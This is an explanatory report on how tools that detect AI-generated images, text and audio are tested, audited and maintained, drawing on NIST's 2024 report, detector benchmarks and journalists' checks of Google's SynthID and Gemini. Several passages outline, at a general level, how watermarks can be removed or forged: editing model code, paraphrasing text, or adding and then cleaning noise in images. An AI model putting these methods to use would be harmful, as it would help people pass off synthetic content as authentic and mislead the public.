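# Testing, auditing and maintaining the tools that authenticate, label and detect synthetic content

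## What NIST asked and how far its report answered

The US government uses the term "synthetic content" for images, video, audio and text that algorithms, including AI systems, have generated or significantly altered. Several kinds of software help people identify it or establish that content is authentic. Some programs read marks that an AI company has embedded in its output, some check signed records attached to a file, and some search the content itself for statistical traces of a generator. Social media platforms, journalists, law enforcement and teachers can all use the results. The programs make mistakes and can lose accuracy as generators change, so someone has to test them, check them independently and keep them working. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, asked the public about this work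 in December 2023 and in November 2024 published a report that partly covers it.

*Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), NIST's November report, discusses how false accusations of cheating with AI have put students' academic futures at risk. It cites a June 2023 *Rolling Stone* article about one such student, whose case involved Turnitin, a company whose detector specialises in student writing. A teacher who receives a score from a detector often has little to check it against. The weight the score deserves depends on how often the detector flags human writing, whether anyone besides the vendor has confirmed that figure, and whether the figure still holds for the current version.

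### Three kinds of tool

A watermark is information embedded in the content itself, in its pixels, sound samples or choice of words. People can see or hear some watermarks, but most of those in AI output are covert, and only matching software can read them. One well-known scheme for text works on tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. At each step, a hash function turns the preceding text into a pseudo-random number, which is used to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, and the model slightly favours green tokens. The detection software recomputes the lists and counts the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green at every step, unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 is more than five standard deviations above that and would hardly ever arise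 by chance. Whoever runs the software has to set the threshold, the count above which the result is positive. For images, audio and video, Google's SynthID instead uses one machine-learning system trained to alter the content imperceptibly and a matching one trained to recognise the alteration.

A positive reading is good evidence that the content came from the marked generator, but mistakes and forgery are both possible. NIST reports that, for some text watermarks, researchers used their own unmarked model to write text that detectors classified 80% of the time as bearing another model's mark. An attacker can also insert a few toxic words into genuinely marked text without removing the mark. A negative reading means only that the detector did not find the particular mark it was built for. Many schemes have their own detector, so a person with an image of unknown origin may have to try each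 AI developer's service.

Signed metadata accompanies the content. The main example is Content Credentials, which follow the specification of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry-led group. A camera, an editing program or an AI service writes statements about where the file came from and what happened to it, then signs the statements and the content together with a private cryptographic key. The checker uses the corresponding public key to confirm that neither has changed since. It also examines the certificate that ties the key to a named signer and checks whether its issuer is on a list of trusted issuers.

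A valid record may state either that a camera took the picture or that a model generated it, so a positive result does not by itself show that the content is synthetic. The check establishes that the signer attached this record to this content. NIST compares the signature to a notary's service, which does not make the statements accurate. For example, a camera with built-in AI could sign a photograph that the AI had already altered. Anyone can also issue a certificate to themselves. The signature then passes the mathematical check although nobody has vouched for the signer, and the software has to make that clear to the user. A failed signature suggests a change after signing. If there is no record, the tool that made the file may never have written one, or a platform may have removed it on upload, as many do to protect privacy.

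Content-based detectors use features that tend to differ between authentic and generated material, so they need no embedded mark. These features include shadows that do not match the lighting, the distribution of spatial frequencies in an image, the noise pattern of a camera sensor, and how predictable each word of a text is. Many detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples. They usually output a score between 0 and 1, which a threshold converts into a yes-or-no answer.

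A positive result means that an item resembles the synthetic examples more than the authentic ones. Some authentic items do too, and detectors have flagged human-written English more often when the writer was not a native speaker. The share of positives that are wrong also depends on how common synthetic items are. When NIST asks what level of performance would suffice, its example is a detector that catches 80% of synthetic items with a 1% false positive rate. Among 1,000 essays, 50 of them written by AI, that detector would correctly flag 40 and wrongly flag nine or ten, so roughly one accused student in five would be innocent. If AI wrote only ten of the essays, the detector would flag eight of them and about ten human ones, so most accusations would be false. A negative result is also weak evidence, because detectors often do best on the generators in their training data and can miss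 the output of a new one.

A missing mark does not show that content is authentic. Someone who has the code that runs a model can typically turn off its watermarking by editing that code, without retraining the model. Others can remove a text watermark by having a second model paraphrase the output, or an image watermark by adding noise to the image and then cleaning it up. Suppose half the images in a collection of 100 are synthetic and 30% of those carry a readable mark. Setting aside the marked images leaves 50 authentic and 35 synthetic ones, so about four in ten unmarked images are synthetic. However, NIST says that the absence of provenance data (recorded information about origin and changes) could become a signal in some settings if such data becomes common enough that people can expect to find it.

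### Testing, auditing and maintaining

NIST's glossary, which borrows most of its entries from existing standards, defines a test as running a system or component under specified conditions, observing or recording the results, and evaluating some aspect of the system or component. It separately defines software testing as checking that a product meets its requirements and fulfils its intended purpose. An audit is an "independent review and examination of records and activities" to assess whether a system's controls are adequate and to ensure that its operators comply with established policies and procedures. The glossary has no entry for maintaining, which here means keeping a tool reliable after release by retesting, updating and repairing it and by replacing keys or certificates.

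Testing, auditing and maintaining a university's essay detector require different people and different access. A researcher can test the detector with an account and a few hundred essays of known authorship. An auditor needs independence from the vendor and access to records showing when and why the vendor changed the threshold, how it handled complaints, and whether the version on sale is the one it tested. The auditor also needs a stated requirement to compare those records with, which a good test score does not provide. Maintenance falls mostly to the vendor, which has to notice when a new language model has made last year's error rates obsolete, and respond.

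### From the executive order to the report

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.5(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 240 days to report on existing and potential standards, tools and methods for six purposes (Federal Register, 2023). Four were authenticating content and tracking its provenance, labelling synthetic content, detecting it, and preventing AI systems from producing child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate imagery of real people. The other two were testing the software used for those purposes and "auditing and maintaining synthetic content". Section 4.5(b) called for guidance on detection and authentication tools within 180 days of the report's submission, with periodic updates, and required the guidance to include measures for the same six purposes.

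NIST (2023) issued a request for information on 21 December 2023 that listed eleven topics on synthetic content and gave the public until 2 February 2024 to respond. The last two topics were testing the software, and auditing and maintaining the tools. Other topics were related to these, including how well labels withstand manipulation of the content, how hostile users might get round them, and whether small organisations could afford the techniques.

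In a separate part of the request, on managing the risks of generative AI, NIST asked more about what happens after release. It asked about the "efficacy, validity, and long-term stability" of watermarking techniques and content authentication tools, including in works derived from the original. It also asked for repeatable ways to verify that such techniques work, criteria that define an error or incident, and rules on tracing and disclosing errors. Together, these questions nearly outline a maintenance regime, although NIST did not present them that way.

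The draft report followed on 29 April 2024, with comments due by 2 June. NIST invited comments on the "testing, evaluation, and auditing techniques" in the draft, though its table of contents had a chapter on testing and none on auditing. The final version came out on 20 November 2024. The law firm Covington & Burling described it as fulfilling Section 4.5(a).

The request reworded one phrase from the order, and the original wording later returned. NIST's *Synthetic Content* (2023), a web page about the assignment that the agency created on the day of the request, kept the order's wording.

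| Document | Date | Wording of the last item |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, Section 4.5(a) | 30 October 2023 | "auditing and maintaining synthetic content" |
| NIST's request for information | 21 December 2023 | "Auditing and maintaining tools for analyzing synthetic content labeling and authentication" |
| NIST's web page on the assignment | 21 December 2023, updated 29 April 2024 | "Auditing and maintaining synthetic content" |
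| NIST's draft report | 29 April 2024 | "auditing and maintaining synthetic content" |
| NIST's final report | 20 November 2024 | "auditing and maintaining synthetic content" |

The two wordings describe different work. Auditing a tool means examining software, its records and its operation, while auditing synthetic content would presumably mean examining the content, for instance to check whether a company's generated images carry the marks they should. What maintaining synthetic content would involve is less clear, and neither the order nor the report explains it. The request's wording seems to be a sensible correction of a badly drafted clause. NIST may have returned to the order's wording because the report had to fulfil the order. The report's statement of scope does not mention maintaining tools, and the chapters largely match that statement.

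### What the report covers and what it leaves out

NIST addresses the request's topic on testing software briefly, in a chapter of under three pages and a two-page appendix. It describes how evaluators run tools on labelled items and score the results, and it names several gaps in current practice.

NIST's report barely covers auditing. The word appears in the summary's list of purposes and in the glossary, but not in the chapters between. Some passages do concern the independence of evaluations. NIST observes that C2PA has been evaluated mainly through the coalition's own modelling of the harms its system might cause, and suggests further threat evaluation and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat a system. It advises readers to treat a set of company case studies on labelling as self-reported. It also recommends that evaluators share data and code so that independent researchers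 can reproduce their results. An appendix lists standards that an auditor might use, including ISO/IEC 42001 on how organisations should manage AI systems. But the report does not specify which requirements an auditor should apply to a watermark reader or a detector, who would be qualified to do the work, or what access to keys, thresholds and logs a vendor should give.

NIST makes useful remarks about maintenance, but they are scattered across sections on other subjects. It calls detection a "constant cat-and-mouse game" in which generators improve and adversaries adapt as soon as a new method appears. How a checker should treat expired or revoked certificates is harder to define for signed metadata than for websites. This matters because a photograph may circulate for years after the certificate behind its signature has lapsed. Keys stored inside cameras can be stolen. Metadata will need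 to move to new systems as file formats go out of date, and the filters that block abusive prompts need updates when patterns of abuse change. In a chapter on the life cycle of AI systems, NIST also recommends collecting reports of false positives and false negatives from users once a tool is in operation. It gives no schedule for retesting, sets no level of error at which a vendor should repair or withdraw a tool, and assigns nobody to act on users' reports.

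NIST's report answered the question about long-term stability only a little better. NIST examines at length whether watermarks survive editing and attack, and reports that researchers have consistently found most current schemes vulnerable to removal. In one result for short texts of about 225 words, repeated paraphrasing cut the detection rate to 20%. Even an intact watermark can become useless over time if the company that made it retires the software that reads it or changes the key. This risk is greatest with private schemes, where only a few selected parties can read the mark. NIST notes that whoever holds the detection tools for such a scheme must be trusted and may become a bottleneck, but does not consider what happens if that holder stops offering the service.

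### What WITNESS told NIST

Of the responses to the request, WITNESS's *Request for Information Related to NIST's Assignments* (2024) bears most directly on whether the tools work outside the company that built them. WITNESS, an international human rights organisation that helps people use video to defend their rights, granted that invisible watermarks such as SynthID increasingly withstand cropping, filters and compression. But it objected that different companies' watermarks and detectors do not work together, so a platform may be unable to detect a generator's watermark with enough confidence to act on it. A developer that tests its own detector on its own output would miss this failure, so any test of how watermarks perform in circulation would have to pair one company's watermarks with another's detectors.

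WITNESS also argued that responsibility for transparency runs along the whole chain, from developers of foundation models and sellers of generative tools to the publishers and platforms that distribute the results, and that ordinary people should not have to work out alone whether something is synthetic. NIST's final report has a different emphasis, listing as a barrier that users "need to understand how to use watermark detectors and interpret the results". The two positions are compatible, since a platform can run the detector and still have to explain the result, but they lead to different priorities for maintenance. If platforms are the main users, a broken detector is an operational fault that a contract or a regulator could oblige someone to fix. If members of the public rely on a free website, they may never find out that it gave them a wrong answer.

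WITNESS belongs to C2PA and co-chaired the coalition's taskforce on threats and harms when it wrote about signed metadata. It still named insufficient consultation of civil society and human rights groups around the world as one of the main risks of such schemes. NIST described the harms exercise as self-conducted, but at least one outside interest took part through WITNESS, although that did not make it an independent audit.

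### After the order

In January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which removed the duty to write the follow-up guidance. The guidance would have been due in May 2025 if the 180 days had run from the report's publication. That duty was the only provision that would have obliged the government to return to auditing and maintenance and to keep its advice current. According to Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, the administration's plan includes combating synthetic media in the legal system and building an "AI evaluations ecosystem". The synthetic media aim is much narrower than the scope of Section 4.5.

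NIST's later work on synthetic content has tended towards research. Its AI Safety Institute invited proposals for research on the risks of synthetic content, especially the risks outlined in the November report. Proposals could cover new techniques or improvements to existing ones, but the invitation set no requirements for tools already on the market.

Other governments have since taken up some of the same questions. In July 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes published its *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* (2025), led jointly by Australia and Canada. France, the European Commission, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom also support it, but the United States is not listed as a supporter. The agenda is not binding. It proposes mapping how authentication standards interact across platforms, so that organisations can find weaknesses and coordinate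 repairs. This is closer to maintenance than most of what NIST published. The Network also found a "notable lack of systematic, realistic and standardised evaluations and benchmarks" for both provenance techniques and detectors.

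## Controlled tests on labelled data

In a controlled test, the evaluator runs the tool on items whose origins are known, compares its answers with those origins and counts the errors. NIST's report describes this procedure, which applies to watermark readers as well as content-based detectors. How useful the error rates are to a teacher or picture editor depends on which items the evaluator chose and which statistic the evaluator reports.

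### From labels to error rates

The evaluator assembles a test set and labels each item positive if it is synthetic or carries the watermark, and negative otherwise. The tool then scores each item without access to these labels, which are the ground truth. The evaluator counts every score above a chosen threshold, often 0.5, as a flag.

The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of synthetic items that the tool flags as synthetic, and the false positive rate is the share of authentic items that it flags. Accuracy is the share of all items that the tool classifies correctly. Precision is the share of flagged items that are synthetic, which matters most to someone holding a flagged item. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

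Suppose a platform checks 10,000 images, of which 1% are synthetic, with a tool that catches 80% of those.

| Tool | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate of 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% | 98.8% |
| False positive rate of 0.01% | 80 | about 1 | 99% | 99.8% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | undefined | 99.0% |

At a 1% false positive rate, more than half the flags are wrong, yet the tool is nearly 99% accurate. A program that never flags anything would be slightly more accurate, because almost all the images are authentic. In general, if a share *p* of items is synthetic, precision equals *p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR), where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. When *p* is small, precision depends mainly on the false positive rate.

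The second row is optimistic, because a stricter threshold usually removes some true alarms along with the false ones. Some researchers therefore fix the false positive rate first, for example at 0.01%, and report the true positive rate at that level. The argument for this, which NIST notes, is that wrongly calling a person's work AI-generated can be extremely damaging, and the more common statistics balance that error against missed detections.

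Demonstrating a very low false positive rate requires a large test set. To show with 95% confidence that a tool's rate is below 0.01%, an evaluator must test about 30,000 independent authentic items without a single false positive. If the true rate were 0.01%, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* such items would be 0.9999 to the power *n*, which falls to 5% at about 30,000 items. Thousands of frames from the same few videos would not meet this requirement, because they are not independent.

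The area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC) does not depend on one chosen threshold. It is the area under a plot of the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a random synthetic item scores higher than a random authentic one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A tool with a high AUC can still be useless when the false positive rate must be low. If 5% of authentic items score above every synthetic item and the other 95% score below them all, the AUC is 0.95, but the tool detects no synthetic items at a 1% false positive rate.

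The equal error rate, common in audio research, is the error rate at the threshold where the false positive rate equals the false negative rate (the share of synthetic items that the tool misses). NIST's appendix mistakenly defines it as the point where recall and the false negative rate are equal. Those two always add up to 100%, so every detector would have an equal error rate of 50% by that definition. An evaluator can also weight misses and false alarms differently and look for the threshold with the lowest weighted total of errors. This would suit a university that considers one false accusation worse than many missed AI-written essays.

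### Watermarks, metadata and human judges

Evaluators first test a watermark on labelled items, marked and unmarked, that nobody has altered. They repeat the test after everyday changes such as compression, cropping or light rewording to measure robustness, and after deliberate attempts to remove or forge the mark to measure security. NIST also includes distortion, which is how much the mark degrades the content. People can rate the quality, or software can compare the marked and unmarked versions. If the generator adds the mark while creating the content, no unmarked version exists, so evaluators have to judge the output directly or check how well it follows the prompt.

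A detection rate alone is a poor measure of a watermark, because improving one property can weaken another. A stronger alteration is easier for a detector to read but more noticeable to people. Repeating the same information throughout an image helps it survive editing but leaves less room for other data. Results also depend on the test material. The answer to "1 + 1 =" allows almost no choice of words in which to embed a text watermark, and a test on long essays would miss that weakness.

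Signed metadata is fairly easy to find but harder to validate and interpret. C2PA's harms modelling covers risks such as lost privacy and overreliance on the system, but it is qualitative and does not try to measure how well the scheme delivers its benefits. NIST calls for additional methods, including quantitative ones. User research that NIST cites shows why the benefits need measuring. Provenance information lowered people's trust in manipulated media, as intended, but when that information appeared incomplete or falsified, people trusted even honest media less than they did with no provenance information.

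When a tool advises a person who makes the final decision, the evaluator should score that person's decisions and compare them with those of people working without the tool. The time people take and the difficulty they report are also relevant. Earlier research is not a reliable source for the unaided baseline because its results differ so much. In one 2023 study, experienced chatbot users classified answers correctly 61% to 100% of the time, depending on language and subject, while another study from that year found people's judgements of text indistinguishable from chance.

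### Ranking well and scoring badly

*2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest that NIST ran between April 2024 and January 2025 to test text detectors. Some teams built generators to summarise about 25 news articles in at most 250 words and make the result pass as human writing. Others built detectors, which scored each summary without access to the articles. Summaries from one round of generators went into the next detector test, which made the material more varied.

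The last column below gives the highest false positive rate, at 95% confidence, that a detector could still have after making no errors on the human summaries. It is calculated from the number of those summaries.

| Round | AI summaries | Human summaries | Detector teams | Rate still possible after no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 40 | 11 | 7.2% |
| 2 | 430 | 100 | 8 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 1,503 | 180 | 6, plus a NIST baseline | 1.7% |

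Even the third round could not have shown that a detector was safe to use on a large number of students. The calculation is also optimistic because it treats the human summaries as independent, although there were four on each topic. One of the pilot's reported statistics was the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 10%, which would produce 990 false alarms in the example of 10,000 images.

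The pilot is more informative about calibration, which is how well a score works as a probability. Iyer and colleagues measured it separately for the two kinds of summary, using the Brier score, the average squared difference between a detector's score and the truth (1 for AI text, 0 for human text). AUC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. A detector that gave every AI summary 0.02 and every human one 0.01 would have a perfect AUC but would miss every AI summary at a threshold of 0.5.

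Some real entries had a milder form of this problem. In the first round, one detector reached an AUC of 0.968 against summaries by GPT-4, but its Brier score on human summaries was 0.234, which means its root-mean-square score was about 0.48 on text that should have scored 0. Iyer and colleagues regard a Brier score above 0.25 as a sign of poor calibration, and several entries exceeded that. They warn that treating these detectors' scores as probabilities, with a threshold of 0.5, could cause many false positives even when the AUC is close to 1.

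AUC scores generally rose from round to round, which Iyer and colleagues take as a sign that detectors improved. That may be right, but the test sets changed, and five of the eleven teams, perhaps the weaker ones, had left by the third round. The remaining teams submitted many variants (161 in the last round, counting NIST's own) and could see their results on a leaderboard. The best of many attempts on the same summaries is likely to score higher on them than on new ones.

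### Unfamiliar generators and images in circulation

NIST considers unrepresentative test data a central weakness of current practice. A test set should resemble the content the tool will process in use, including its subjects, languages, file sizes and compression. Many video datasets fall well short of this because volunteer actors perform the authentic clips in a few settings and researchers make the synthetic ones with a handful of tools. The test data should also include output from generators that were absent from the detector's training data. NIST cited a 2022 paper in which image detectors were 50% to 62% accurate on unfamiliar generators, and a 2023 paper that reported 61% to 70%. Both papers predate current detectors and generators.

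In the third round of the text pilot, one detector had an AUC of 0.997 against seven of a rival team's summarisers but 0.497, or chance, against two others from the same team. Its scores were confident in both cases, close to 1 for summaries from the seven and close to 0 for those from the two. An average across all nine would have hidden this difference.

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested image detectors on pictures that had circulated online. The benchmark has 600 images that AI generated or edited, mostly from fact-checking sites, news reports and social media posts, and 638 genuine photographs of related subjects. A human reviewer accepted an image as AI-made only if there was evidence about that particular image, such as the creator's admission, the original photograph or a published investigation. A false caption was not enough, since people also attach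 false captions to real photographs. The researchers did not use a detector to select images, because that would have favoured detectors that resembled it.

The test covered 24 systems in three groups: detectors that analyse only the image, multimodal language models trained for forensic work, and general-purpose multimodal models. The table gives the average for each group. Balanced accuracy is the mean of two shares, the share of AI images that a system classifies correctly and the share of photographs that it classifies correctly, so it does not depend on how many of each the test contains.

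| Group | Systems | AI images caught | Photographs wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual detectors | 10 | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| Forensic language models | 6 | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| General-purpose models | 8 | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |

The best system, Gemini-3.8-Flash, caught 60% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs. All ten visual detectors did worse than they had on average across eight earlier benchmarks. One that the researchers had trained themselves fell from 95% balanced accuracy to 61%. A better threshold would not have fixed this, because the detector had largely lost the ability to rank AI images above photographs, with its AUC falling from 0.99 to 0.57.

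Running several detectors together has limited benefit. For 37% of the AI images, at least three quarters of the 24 systems classified the image as real. Yu and colleagues also tried pairing systems from different groups and flagging an image if either system did. This caught more AI images but raised more false alarms, and balanced accuracy improved in only 35 of the 80 pairings of a visual detector with a general-purpose model.

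Small edits were especially hard. The benchmark includes 20 edited pictures with their originals, and a system passed a pair only if it flagged the edit and accepted the original. Gemini passed eight, the most of any system. Every system failed a pair in which someone had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted the edited version as evidence that a fire hazard was gone.

Part of the general-purpose models' lead came from information around the picture. The researchers tested 126 AI images both as found and cropped to remove the surrounding post. Cropping lowered these models' average catch rate by 12.8 percentage points. Where it removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a visible watermark, and text describing the supposed event, the rate fell by 44.8 points. A person checking a social media post can legitimately use such clues, but someone who receives only the image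 will not have them. Some models' training data may also have included some of the pictures or articles debunking them.

Performance also depends on what the generator was asked to do. *DetectZoo* (Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues, 2026) found that statistical text detectors fell close to chance on human text that a language model had rewritten or polished, while text that a model had written from scratch was comparatively easy to detect. The paper concludes that evaluators should report AUC separately for each task. One image detector, which looks for traces of a particular generation method, was near chance on several sets of images from older generators but up to 97% accurate on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Audio detectors built on large speech models did well on a standard 2019 test of fake speech, although they had not trained on it.

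### Repeating published results

DetectZoo, released in June 2026, makes it easier for researchers to repeat one another's tests, as NIST recommends. It is a free software package that runs 61 detectors (36 for text, 15 for images and 10 for audio) through a single test procedure and loads 22 public datasets. Previously, each detector tended to come with its own way of preparing data and calculating results, so figures from different papers were not comparable.

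Ebrahimi and colleagues used the package to repeat published tests and reproduced many of the results. For example, they measured an AUC of 0.826 for a text detector called RADAR, against a published 0.829. They failed to reproduce others, including the result for GECScore, a detector that judges a text by how much grammatical correction it needs. Its developers had reported an AUC of 0.892 on a set of news articles, but Ebrahimi and colleagues used the configuration in the original paper and got an average of 0.454, slightly worse than chance. The error could be in the original test or in the repeat. A simpler detector in the same set of tests matched its published figure, which makes a general fault in the data or scoring less likely.

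Ebrahimi and colleagues could not make other comparisons because materials were missing. They substituted a different score for one detector because its developers had not released the trained classifier, and the rewritten texts for one test were unavailable. The package gives researchers a common way to compare detectors, but it does not cover video, and its datasets are snapshots, so a good result may not hold for newer generators.

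### Fairness, attacks and legal limits

A detector's average error rate can hide unequal treatment of different groups. Suppose 10% of students are not native speakers of English, and a detector wrongly flags 7.3% of their essays but only 0.3% of everyone else's. Its overall false positive rate is 1%. NIST observes that mainstream tests generally cover validity, reliability, safety, security and resilience, but not fairness, privacy, explainability or accountability. Measuring fairness takes a lot of data because the evaluator needs enough authentic items from every group. The 30,000 essays that would demonstrate a very low error rate overall would be too few to demonstrate it for any single group.

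Tests of deliberate evasion are incomplete, since mainstream ones often omit known attacks and some defences that withstood one set of attacks have failed against another. Tools meant to block or identify synthetic versions of child sexual abuse material are harder to develop and test because it is generally illegal to produce, possess or access the material.

### Limits of the design

Evaluators choose the mix of synthetic and authentic items in a test, and it is usually very different from the mix in use. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, where nearly half the images were AI-made, Gemini flagged 360 AI images and ten photographs, so 97% of its flags were right. If the same error rates applied to 10,000 images of which 1% were synthetic, Gemini would flag 60 AI images and about 155 photographs, and only 28% of its flags would be right. The share of correct flags at a newsroom or platform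 therefore depends on how much synthetic content reaches it, which a labelled test cannot measure.

The need for ground truth also limits which items can enter a test. Yu and colleagues could include only fabrications that somebody had exposed or disclosed, and a single fact-checking site supplied 131 of the 600. Fabrications that fooled everyone are missing, and detectors may do worse on those. Evaluators who generate their own synthetic items avoid this problem, but their items are less like those in circulation. Either way, evaluators need to know whether each item is synthetic, and often there is no clear answer. The text pilot excluded text people had written with AI help, although a university may receive a great deal of it.

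A test result also applies only to the version and settings of the tool that was tested. Yu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for every visual detector and published the names of the model files they ran. A company that builds a service on one of those models may choose another threshold, shrink images before analysis or replace the model without telling users. The published error rates would then not apply to its service.

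## Checks of tools already in use

A company can change a detection service without telling anyone, so outsiders who want to know how it currently behaves have to test it themselves. Most of the checks described here come from journalists and fact-checkers, who usually see only the final answer on the screen. Their samples are small, but unlike most laboratory tests, their checks cover the chatbot or web page that passes the detector's result to the user.

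### How an outsider runs a check

The checker starts with files of known origin, such as a photograph from their own phone and an image they have just generated. They submit both to the tool, record the exact question, the time and the answer, and repeat the query in a new session. If another service can read the same mark, they try that too. They compare the answers with the known origins and with each other, then send any errors and the files to the tool's maker so that the maker can try to reproduce the errors.

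A watermark check can go wrong at several points. The generator may have failed to embed a readable mark, or later editing may have damaged it. The detector may miss a mark or find one in an unmarked file. The chatbot or web page may misreport what the detector found. The tool may also be right and the checker wrong, if somebody edited a photograph with AI without saying so. Checkers can separate some of these causes by changing one thing at a time.

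Misleading wording can cause errors even when the software works. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page for its Gemini chatbot, states that if Gemini detects no SynthID watermark, Google's AI did not create or edit the file. The same page also says that a small edit may leave no detectable watermark and that many alterations can make a watermark undetectable. A user who took the first statement literally could wrongly rule out Google's AI as the source of an image whose watermark Gemini had missed.

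### Contradictory answers from Gemini

In July 2026, the fact-checking website Lead Stories traced one fault to the Gemini chatbot, which had given its staff conflicting answers about whether a video carried a SynthID watermark. *Warning* describes the experiment Schenk then ran. Schenk used Gemini to generate a picture of a robot, used a phone to photograph a person, and made a short video of each. In each of four new chats, Schenk uploaded one file, asked whether it had a SynthID watermark, then did the same with its counterpart. Two chats began with the authentic file and two with the AI-made one.

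In all four chats, Gemini repeated its answer about the first file when asked about the second, so it could report the same robot picture as marked or unmarked depending on the order of upload. A damaged watermark would not produce that pattern, and a faulty detector is an unlikely cause. Schenk suspected that Gemini called the detector correctly and then confused the results. Colleagues reproduced the fault with other files, and an unmarked image could determine the answer for a marked video uploaded after it. Four chats were enough to find this fault because it occurred every time, but they would have been far too few to find one that occurred once in a thousand queries.

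Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had released a fix worldwide, and Schenk's retest appeared to confirm this. It remained unknown how long the fault had existed and how many people had received a wrong answer. An auditor with access to Google's version history and error logs could try to find out.

Logs matter even more when a fault does not recur. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) concerns a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest, which the White House posted in January. Less than an hour earlier, the Homeland Security Secretary had posted a picture of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. The reporters uploaded the crying version, a cropped copy of it and the earlier picture to Gemini. According to Gemini's output, SynthID results indicated that Google AI had probably generated or modified the crying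 version and its cropped copy, and the reporters published a story on that basis.

When asked again, at Google's suggestion, Gemini called the crying version authentic, described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic and did not mention SynthID. Less than an hour later, it said SynthID showed that the image was not made with Google AI.

The "authentic" answer was clearly a chatbot error, since Gemini described the wrong expression and gave no sign of having used the watermark check. The other two answers are harder to judge because, although the White House did not dispute that the picture was doctored, outsiders did not know whether Google's AI had done it. Gemini's original answer may have been a false positive, or its last answer may have been a false negative.

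Google could not reproduce the original answer and asked for the files and the exact prompt. The reporters supplied the files but had not saved the prompt, so they gave Google enough information to look up the queries in its logs. Google never explained the discrepancy. An auditor with access to those logs could have checked whether the detector had returned a positive result or Gemini had made one up.

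### Google's detector without the chatbot

Google also has a separate website, SynthID Detector, which reads the watermark without a chatbot. At first, the *SynthID Detector onboarding form* required applicants to be active journalists or verification professionals and to apply from a work email address. Google opened the site to everyone on 7 October 2026, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*.

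The Detector website covers more generators than the earlier public tools. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, it recognises marks in content from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, notes that Gemini reads only Google's marks and OpenAI's checker reads only OpenAI's. An outsider can now submit a Google-made image to both Gemini and the Detector, and a disagreement would suggest a fault in Gemini. A disagreement over an OpenAI image would be normal, because Gemini does not read OpenAI's marks.

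Two weeks after the public release, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that the Detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who had posted the images denied that they were. Google updated the tool after the investigation.

Full Fact reasonably described the images only as "apparently real", because the evidence of authenticity it cites is the posters' own denial. A politician may not know that an aide retouched a picture with AI, or may not want to admit it. In that case the Detector's result was correct, since a SynthID mark can indicate an edit as well as full generation. If no AI tool had touched the pictures, either the detector found a mark that was not there or the website presented a doubtful signal as a definite one. A damaged watermark is not a plausible cause, because damage leads to missed marks. Google's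 update to the tool makes a fault on its side more likely, but companies also update tools to change a threshold or clarify a message. To settle the question, an auditor would need the original camera files, the editing history and the detector's scores before and after the update.

Five disputed images also show little about how often the tool errs. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that people make about a million SynthID verification requests a day across Google's services. If half of those requests were for unmarked files and the detector wrongly flagged one in a thousand of them, there would be 500 false positives a day. Full Fact's five cases are compatible with that error rate and with a much higher one. Google acknowledges in the Detector's FAQ that the tool can, in very rare cases, flag content that never had a watermark.

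Google's SynthID watermark worked as intended in July 2026, when the fact-checking site Snopes found it in a picture of US Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed. The picture was believable because McConnell had gone into hospital in June and had hardly appeared in public since. It spread widely on social media before Snopes found the watermark, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* adds that the watermark had survived screenshots, which would normally have discarded any signed metadata.

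In this case the generator embedded a mark, the mark lasted and the detector found it. This is good evidence that SynthID can survive ordinary sharing, but weaker evidence about its overall reliability, because a hoax whose mark the detector misses is unlikely to be reported as a SynthID failure.

### Five detectors and 15 war photographs

Makers of content-based detectors have to decide how much AI editing should count as a positive. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) report a test that shows how much this decision matters. They carried it out for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources.

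Blachez and colleagues chose 15 images related to the US–Iran war from sources such as Reuters, the *New York Times* and Google Earth. They made two altered versions of each with ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. One version had better lighting and a blurred background. The other changed the image's meaning, for example by showing a missile hitting a ship or smoke over a nuclear facility. They submitted all 45 images to five detectors, using the free or cheapest version of each, and counted an image as flagged if it scored 50% or more. The table shows how many of the 15 images in each group the tools flagged.

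| Detector | Authentic | Lightly edited | Heavily edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |

Hive's last figure is uncertain because Blachez and colleagues give it both as nine images and as 73.33%, which would be eleven.

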